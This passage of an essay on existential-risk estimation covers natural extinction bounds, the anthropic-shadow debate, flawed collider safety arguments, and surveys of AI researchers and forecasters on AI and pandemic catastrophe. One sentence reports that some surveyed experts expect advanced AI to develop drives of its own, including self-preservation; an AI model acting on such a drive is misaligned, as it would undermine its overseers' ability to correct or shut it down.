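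| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.069% | 0.012% |

The lowest figure, equivalent to 1 in 870,000 a year, is close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards together. But a genus can outlive several of its species, as *Homo* has, so its survival is weaker evidence about the danger to any one species.

The one-in-a-million and 10% figures are the chances that humanity would survive 200,000 years at the bounding rates, not the probabilities that the true rate exceeds those bounds. Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone who strongly expected a high rate might still believe in one after seeing this record. Suppose the annual rate must be either 1 in 14,000 or almost zero, and someone initially considers the high rate a thousand times more likely than the low one. Given humanity's survival, they should now consider it a thousand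 times less likely than the low one. But if the high rate were 1 in 87,000, they should still consider it a hundred times more likely.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives a rough estimate instead of a bound, using the formula 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without an extinction. The result is about 1 in 600,000 a year, or 0.017% per century. By any of these figures, a programme that eliminated every natural cause of extinction would lower this century's risk by less than one percentage point, and probably by less than 0.12 percentage points.

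### Other species and known hazards

The bounds fit the record of similar species, and would look doubtful if those species had died out much faster. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the median for humans and their close extinct relatives is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

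The rates of known hazards mostly fit these bounds too. Mass extinctions, including minor ones as well as the five largest, have occurred about once every 30 million years. The main exception is large volcanic eruptions, which by one estimate occur once every 17,000 years. That rate is above the tighter bound of 1 in 87,000 per year but slightly below the loosest bound of 1 in 14,000, which the paper says it exceeds.

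However, an eruption would contradict either bound only if it killed everyone, and there is little evidence that even the largest recent one came close. After the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, people in South Africa continued to thrive, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction. Flood basalts, vast lava flows that probably contributed to several mass extinctions, are more dangerous but happen only every 20 to 30 million years.

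### Survivorship bias

Anyone who studies humanity's past will find that humanity survived, however high the extinction rate was. Treating that survival as typical is a form of survivorship bias. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias leads people to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to their model, the point at which humans become able to study their own history. Suppose this is equally likely to happen in any year and usually takes far longer than 200,000 years. The chance of lasting at least t years, given that humans reach this point before dying out, is then:

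(1 + m × t) × e^(−m × t)

Without the correction, the chance is e^(−m × t), which is almost exactly (1 − m)^t when m is small. The correction raises the 10% bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that learned to study their past would mostly have done so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, the species that developed science before going extinct would on average do so after about 1,000 years. Their history would be much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

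The bias would be severe if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then look back on a record that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million), and they think it would be overconfident to consider early science even less likely. The timing of cultural change has also varied. People in parts of Africa were producing art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

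Thomas thinks no correction is needed, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. The disagreement is easiest to see in a simple model like the one in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where a catastrophe occurs with probability P and humans survive it with probability Q. Ćirković and colleagues consider a case where P is 0.5 per period and Q is 0.1. Among the worlds where humans survive, catastrophes occur in only one period in eleven, so survivors who trusted the record would apparently underestimate P by a factor of 5.5.

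But such a world would almost never survive for long. It has a 55% chance of getting through each period, and about one chance in 10^26 of getting through a hundred. Thomas argues that long survival is therefore strong evidence against so high a value of P. The chance of any particular history with n periods and k eruptions, all survived, is:

Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

The first factor doesn't depend on P, so the value of P that fits best is k/n, the frequency that survivors observe, just as it would be for someone estimating the bias of a coin. A Martian who could have observed humanity's destruction if it had happened would reach the same estimate from the same record, and Thomas sees no reason for a human to reach a different one.

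His argument restores the original bounds when applied to human survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask what long survival shows given that humans lived long enough to do science, but that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. In their version where science is equally likely to arise in any year, the choice between the two approaches changes the bounds by less than a factor of two.

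### The age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, look for evidence that avoids survivorship bias. They focus especially on vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. We could never see it destroy another planet, because the light from that planet's destruction would reach us at the same moment as the decay.

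Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes like this were common, few regions of space would last long enough to produce a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the estimated number of habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/T), where T is the average wait for a catastrophe. If T were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth.

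They conclude that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once every billion years, or a probability of about one in ten million per century. On Thomas's view, we could simply use the 13.7 billion years that our region of space has survived. If catastrophes struck once every two billion years on average, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a thousand, so the two methods give similar results.

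This bound is much lower than the one from human survival, but it applies only to natural events that permanently sterilise a planet. It does not cover, for example, a disease that killed every human but left other life unharmed.

### Where the record stops

The survival record can't bound risks our ancestors didn't face. By 2022, humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the weapons carried a 3% risk of extinction every year, or 95% over a century, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving that long. Baum's formula gives 0.4% a year, or about 35% per century, but the figure is that high because the record is short, and it is not evidence that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. The record for engineered pathogens and advanced AI is even shorter.

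Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are far higher than natural ones. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even the lower of Kennedy's odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction that year, almost five times their loosest bound on natural risk. On that bound, natural hazards could account for at most 4% of Ord's 1-in-6 estimate for this century. Almost all of a pessimist's baseline must therefore come from dangers that can't be measured from the long record of human survival, and people estimate those dangers mostly by judgement.

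Baum warns that modern conditions can make natural hazards more dangerous too. A disease that would once have died out with an isolated group could now spread worldwide. Solar storms were harmless for most of human history, but can now damage power grids and satellites. Baum cites seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the Earth and prompted a military reaction, and suggests that someone could mistake a similar event for a nuclear attack.

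Even then, the old bounds help test claims about present dangers. For natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions must have raised that risk at least 14-fold under the loosest bound, or 870-fold under the tightest.

These bounds cover only extinction, which is a more basic limit because an existential catastrophe could also be a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and its modern global form is much newer. An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived could destroy the supply chains that billions of people now depend on. Baum thinks researchers have done little to establish how likely survivors would be to rebuild. If permanent collapse is at all likely, the natural share of existential risk could be higher than these bounds suggest.

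### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is a disputed alternative that is meant to estimate the total risk of human extinction, including the risk from new technology. It assumes that each of us is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. If so, we are unlikely to be among the first 1%, and the total number of births will probably not exceed a hundred times the number so far. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, uses a version of this reasoning to estimate a risk of global catastrophe of 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century.

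The most widely accepted objection is that we are more likely to exist if more people exist, which cancels the shift toward predicting a short future. Simpson tries to avoid this objection by treating humanity as one of many civilisations of unknown size. Philosophers also disagree about which observers to count. Even a sound version of the argument wouldn't show which hazards the risk came from, so it couldn't provide a baseline for a project that addresses only one of them.

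### When the calculation may be wrong

Physicists sometimes calculate the chance of a disaster from theory instead of from past survival. These calculations can give extremely small numbers, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

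P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we think catastrophe is still very unlikely, and give that one chance in a thousand as well. The probability of catastrophe is then:

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 = about 10^-6

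This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

One chance in a thousand may be generous to the report. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways for an argument to fail:

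- **The theory is wrong.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.
- **The model leaves something out.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.
- **The calculation contains a mistake.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

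When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the argument should usually raise the estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. Similar doubt applies to the upper bound of 1 in 14,000 a year on natural extinction. The fossil dates or the assumption of a constant rate could be wrong, so nobody should be 99.9999% confident in that bound.

### Particle colliders

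Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the Earth into strange matter. Dar and colleagues used astronomical evidence to put the chance below two in a hundred million over the collider's planned ten years. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than Dar and colleagues' upper limit on the risk.

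In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found that the physicists had also misinterpreted their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound allows a 63% chance that it would destroy the Earth in that time. Kent also stresses that the bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk could be far below it.

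Some tiny probabilities have no calculation behind them. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, but that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could have produced this number, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested Compton had made it up.

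Tegmark and Bostrom later argued that the collider's safety case had ignored survivorship bias. Natural collisions of the same kind happen at least a thousand times as often as those in accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom's upper bound of one catastrophe per billion years implies a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues treat this as a real flaw, discovered five years after the collider began running. If Thomas is right, the original argument had no such flaw and the correction was wrong, but in either case experts had published an unsound argument about a risk to humanity's survival.

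The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes. A safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano gave three successive reasons not to worry:

1. Black holes that small should evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have trapped, with no ill effect.
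3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases where the previous ones fail, but they also asked how reliable the whole would have to be. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk from possible errors in the analysis must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for further analysis before the collider went ahead.

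Their case is weakest on this last figure. A mistake in a safety analysis doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and 0.15% could be too high for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true about physics. But showing this takes a further argument, which others would have to check. The collider's safe operation since then adds little, because ten years without a disaster are strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 20%.

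### The smallest reduction anyone can claim

Suppose engineers redesign an experiment so that the calculated chance of catastrophe falls by 90%, from one in a billion to one in ten billion. If possible errors contribute another one in a million, the total risk falls by less than 0.1%. Cancelling the experiment would remove the whole risk, but any estimate of that reduction would depend almost entirely on a guess about the errors.

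Checking the argument can lower the estimate much further. If the first argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and a second, independent argument cuts the chance that both are wrong to one in a hundred thousand, the estimated risk falls from about one in a million to about one in ninety million. However, this changes only the evidential probability, as when the astronomer searches the sky and finds nothing.

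The same difficulty applies to Bostrom's reduction of one in a hundred million. Suppose the reasoning behind a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, in which case the project would increase existential risk by one in a hundred thousand. The expected harm would cancel the entire benefit.

This doesn't make every action suspect. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, and reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. But a project that changes how people handle dangerous technology could plausibly backfire, so anyone who claims that it reduces risk by one in a hundred million needs a reason to think the expected harm from backfiring is even smaller.

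## What experts and forecasters say the risk is

Humanity's long survival puts almost no limit on the danger from engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so for those hazards the starting level of risk is a matter of somebody's judgement. Ord's 1 in 6 for the hundred years to 2120 is one such judgement, and the median of 19% from the 2008 Oxford conference is another. The two totals are close enough to look like confirmation of each other. Aird (2020), who compiled the database of existential risk estimates, also lists figures for separate hazards, and these agree much less well:

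| Hazard | 2008 conference: median chance of extinction by 2100 | Ord in 2020: chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | included in "other" |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Other human-made hazards | no figure | 2% |
| All hazards together | 19% | 16.7% |

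Ord's estimate for nuclear war is a tenth of the conference's, even though he counts outcomes other than extinction and his deadline is twenty years later, both of which should make his estimates higher. The 2008 participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as dangerous as superintelligent AI, so preventing the misuse of nanotechnology would have looked as important as making AI safe. Twelve years later, Ord attributed three fifths of the total risk to AI and put nanotechnology among the "other" hazards. By his estimates, preventing its misuse could reduce the risk by at most two percentage points.

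Ord warns that his numbers are neither completely objective nor precise, and that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". If his estimate of the total risk is accurate to within about a factor of three, the total could be anywhere from about 5.6% to 50%. A 10% relative reduction would then remove between 56 and 500 basis points.

Some critics think Ord is wrong by much more than that. In a 2020 reply, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over the coming century and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. These estimates are 200 times and about 17,000 times lower than Ord's, though Fodor considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. He also said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, since he made them mostly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

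The risk estimate for a single hazard can also leave out the harm it does by making other hazards worse. Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at 0.1 percentage points. But in an interview he guessed that if climate change were not an issue, total risk over the century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage point lower, because international tensions would ease and people now working on the climate could turn to other dangers. The 0.1-point estimate therefore limits only how much a climate project could reduce existential risk directly.

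The astronomer Martin Rees is often quoted alongside Ord, but they estimated different risks. In 2003 Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct, and the survivors might rebuild. Aird's database still includes Rees's figure among eight estimates of total risk, which average 18.2% per century. Removing it lowers the average to 13.5%, but the median only from 17.6% to 17%.

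Careful readers can disagree about what an old estimate covers. Beard, Rowe and Fox, who reviewed methods for quantifying existential hazards, recorded that the 2008 conference set no time frame for its predictions about separate hazards. Aird thinks they are mistaken, because the wording of the original report suggests that the predictions run to 2100.

### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tried to improve risk estimates by having participants debate them. According to Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the organisers recruited 170 people, half of them specialists in the relevant hazards and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Participants first made forecasts alone. They could revise them after specialists had talked with other specialists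 and superforecasters with other superforecasters, again after the two types of group had debated each other, and once more after reading what the other groups had written. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Superforecasters and specialists were still far apart after these arguments. In the final round, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, while the median specialist gave 10.25%. For the same event by 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.25% and the median specialist gave 1.22%.

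The gap is much wider for worse events. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths per year from biological catastrophes as the superforecasters' do, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. One likely reason is that there is no past case of human extinction to check views against, as there is for pandemics. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population.

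The specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 140, which is enough to reverse a policy. Clancy asked whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it would also let small groups engineer lethal viruses sooner. In one version of his model, using the specialists' estimates, faster science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for faster science to be a mistake on the superforecasters' estimates, which Clancy leans towards.

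Someone who trusts both groups equally should average their estimates, which gives a risk much closer, in proportion, to the specialists' figure. If the superforecasters' risk is 1 unit and the specialists' is 140, the average is 70.5, which is half the specialists' figure and 70 times the superforecasters'. Even a reader who gives the specialists only a one-in-ten chance of being right should use about 15 units. Staying within a factor of two of the superforecasters' figure requires more than 99% confidence that they are right, which is a lot for any forecast of human extinction.

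### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Most recent estimates concern AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey that the research organisation AI Impacts has run since 2016. The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

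AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. These answers show what researchers thought before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel was asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can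 match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, those figures rise to 5% and 10%. A reader who thinks these two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything in between, would put the chance by 2100 at 6%.

The main group estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and deadlines. The 2019 figure in the table comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

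| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | 19% |
| Metaculus users | July 2019 | No living humans | 2100 | 1% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | none | 10% |
| AI experts, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
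| AI experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | Any catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 15% |

The two medians of 10% match only by coincidence, because they measure different events. One is for a permanent loss with no deadline. The other is for a mass death from which humanity might recover, and is conditional on one assumption about progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar threshold, harm to about a tenth of the world's population, to define disasters from which recovery is generally possible. Even a much larger death toll might not cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, yet they think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

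Anyone who wants to use the panel's 15% as a baseline for existential risk therefore also needs to estimate the chance that such a catastrophe would be permanent. The baseline is 1.5% if that chance is one in ten, and 7.5% if it is one in two. Catastrophes that destroy humanity's prospects without killing many people would add to either figure.

Individual estimates differ even more than group estimates. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The institute's median expert gives a 5% chance, even with rapid progress, of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills only a tenth of humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Roman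 Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is effectively zero.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI researchers' answers cover several different disasters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, and adds that claiming that harm is permanent requires more evidence than claiming that it is severe. Two researchers could both answer 10% even if one puts extinction at 9% and permanent disempowerment at 1%, and the other puts them the other way round. For a project that could prevent only extinction, the first researcher's baseline risk would be nine times the second's.

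Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was framed. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. Those asked when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% chance by 2098, according to Portfolio. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later, and the survey's team said the reason was unclear. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different researchers but assigns them at random, so the groups should hold much the same views. Answers about extinction may also depend heavily on which question is asked.

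Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording of the extinction question is itself alarming. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because earlier descriptions of it were too brief. The article and Grace could both be right, since a well-run survey can still ask a leading question.

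The answer format can affect a survey's results as much as the question does. Kestin and Soares put a version of the researchers' question to the audience of a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. They offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", instead of asking for a number. They counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so someone who thought the chance was one in a million had no way to say so and was counted as 2.5% in the average.

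The audience's median before the talk fell in the range from 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' 2023 median. The answer ranges can't explain all of the difference, because Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", whereas the researchers could allow for future regulation. Their respondents had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because all of these things changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. An experiment that randomly assigned each half of one audience a different answer format would measure the effect of the format.

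The extra assumption is useful for some purposes, however. Someone evaluating a proposed AI law needs to know the risk without that law, and an estimate that already allows for regulation would be too low.

### Medians and means

The median researcher's answer doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. A journalist could accurately report either that experts now see twice the risk or that their opinion has hardly changed, depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

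Medians can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2024, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%, perhaps back to 5%. A few very worried people can dominate a mean, because a single answer of 99% adds as much to it as ninety-nine answers of 1%. The 26% of respondents who answered 25% or more account for at least 6.5 percentage points of the pooled mean of 18.2%.

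For calculating expected value, the mean is usually better than the median, provided one thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. The median ignores how far the other estimates are from the middle. The choice matters because a project that removes a tenth of the risk from AI removes 100 basis points using the 2024 median and 183 using the mean. The gap was proportionally larger among Metaculus users in 2019, whose median was 1% and mean was 8%.

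### Who takes part

AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses to take part in the 2024 survey, and about 10% responded. The results are too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or too low if they were too busy working on safety. The survey's team also thinks the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its list.

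People who have worked at leading AI companies may be more worried, or may only seem so because the worried ones speak up. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of three of these companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half and that Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, many interviewees worked on safety, and most of those who agreed to talk had something they wanted to say.

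Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group thinks of AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. Safety researchers' agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

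The least worried experts also knew the least about the safety literature. Of the 111 people surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. Learning about the subject may make experts more worried, but it might equally be that experts who are already worried read more about it. Only about ten of those surveyed were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

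Kestin and Soares found some evidence that hearing the arguments raises estimates, at least among newcomers. After about an hour of talk and questions at Harvard, the median answer had risen one range, to between 60% and 80%. Among people who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it. Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave the talk, so this was mostly a test of one side's case, although Kestin raised objections on stage. The overall shift is still striking because dozens of hours of debate hadn't brought the tournament's specialists and superforecasters into agreement.

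Agreement between estimates would be more convincing if people had made them independently. Aird points out that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures or discussed them at length. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking AI language models the 2023 survey question word for word. Their 10% is the same as the researchers' median in 2024, but it is hardly independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, some of it about this subject.

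### Nothing to score against

Nobody can check estimates of extinction risk the way weather forecasters check theirs, by looking back at the days they gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about one in ten. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks this puts such claims outside science. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

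Her standard is a little too strict, since no single outcome can disprove a 10% forecast of rain either. The main difficulty is that extinction forecasts can't be checked against a series of outcomes. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful, because nobody would be left to collect a prize for predicting extinction. The tournament's organisers tried to give them a reason by promising prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and by rewarding people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. But those other participants may be wrong, so the second reward doesn't necessarily favour accurate forecasts of the risk.

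Shorter-term questions offer a partial test of these forecasts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster puts the chance at 70%, and the general public puts it at 35%. Some earlier forecasts have already proved wrong. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade before forecasters expected. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but forecasters who were wrong about mathematics could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

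People who estimate existential risk often admit that their numbers have little basis. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2019 that failing to align AI with human aims reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, then called this "kind of a random number" and added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." A funder who compares AI safety with pandemic prevention is relying on some view of the two risks, even if, like many people, they would rather not give a number. Writing that view down at least lets other people object to it.

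### What an uncertain baseline does to a stated reduction

A project that removed a tenth of the existential risk from AI would reduce risk this century by 100 basis points on Ord's estimate and by half a basis point on Fodor's. A funder choosing between two AI projects can ignore this difference, because a project that removes a tenth of the risk does twice as much as one that removes a twentieth, whatever the baseline is. The baseline matters when the projects deal with different hazards. By Ord's figures, removing a tenth of AI risk reduces existential risk three times as much as removing a tenth of the risk from engineered pandemics, and by Fodor's it reduces it 250 times as much.

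Forecasters also disagree about where one hazard stops and another starts. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI, partly because some panel members find it hard to imagine a catastrophe in which AI plays no part. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the deaths could belong to both the AI and pandemic baselines, and adding the two would then count the same risk twice.

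If we only want to know how much a project reduces this century's risk, we can average over the possible baselines. If the risk r is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, its average is 11%, and removing a tenth of it lowers the risk by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

This doesn't work for total risk, because the gain is then f × r × q, where q is the chance of surviving later centuries, and r and q may be connected. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either the danger is permanent, with a risk of 20% this century and almost no chance of surviving all the later ones, or the world is fairly safe, with a risk of 2% this century and a 90% chance of surviving afterwards. A project removes a tenth of this century's risk:

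| | Risk this century (r) | Later-survival chance (q) | Gain in the chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent danger | 20% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Safe future | 2% | 90% | 0.18 points |
| Average of the two gains | | | 0.09 points |
| Gain worked out from average r and average q | 11% | 45% | 0.495 points |

The correct answer is 0.09 percentage points, or 9 basis points. Multiplying the averages gives about 50 basis points, 5.5 times the correct answer, because it combines the high risk of the dangerous world with the good prospects of the safe one. This is the mistake from Thorstad's footnote about biosecurity, with q in place of the length of the future.

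Statisticians would write the difference as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (r × q) = (average r) × (average q) + covariance of r and q

Here the left side is 0.009 and the product of the averages is 0.0495, so the covariance is −0.0405. It is negative because high values of r go with low values of q.

Being more careful about q alone makes the error slightly worse. Strictly, q assumes that humanity survives this century, which would be evidence that the world is safe. Accounting for this raises q from 45% to about 49.6%, and the mistaken estimate to 0.55 points. Yet someone could honestly believe both that the risk is 11% this century and that survivors have an even chance afterwards. Their error would be to assume that the futures saved by the project are like other surviving futures. If the project prevents a catastrophe, the odds are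 ten to one that the world is the dangerous one, because catastrophes are ten times as common there. The right value of q for those futures is only 8.2%, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.082, or 0.09 points.

Reporting the proportional gain in the chance of survival doesn't solve the problem either. q cancels out of that measure when r and q are known, but it doesn't here. Humanity's overall chance of long-run survival is 44.1%, so adding 0.09 points improves it by about 0.2%. The usual formula, f × r/(1 − r), gives 1.2% when applied to the average risk of 11%, which is about six times the correct figure.

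The result would be reversed if high risk now were followed by safety later, which might happen if most of the danger comes from a single transition that will soon be over. Suppose that the 20% risk is followed by a 90% chance of survival, and that the 2% risk continues for so many centuries that q is close to zero. The average r is still 11% and the average q is still 45%, but the project now raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.9 points, ten times as much as before. Surveys that cover only this century can't distinguish between these cases. Forecasters would also have to estimate how safe later centuries will be if the risk this century is high, and how safe they will be if it is low.

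## Whether the effect of one action can be estimated

Someone who knew exactly how dangerous this century is would still have to work out how much of that danger one project removes. They would first need to check that the project lowers the risk itself and not just the estimate of it. The estimate can fall while the danger stays the same, as it did for the astronomer who searched the sky.
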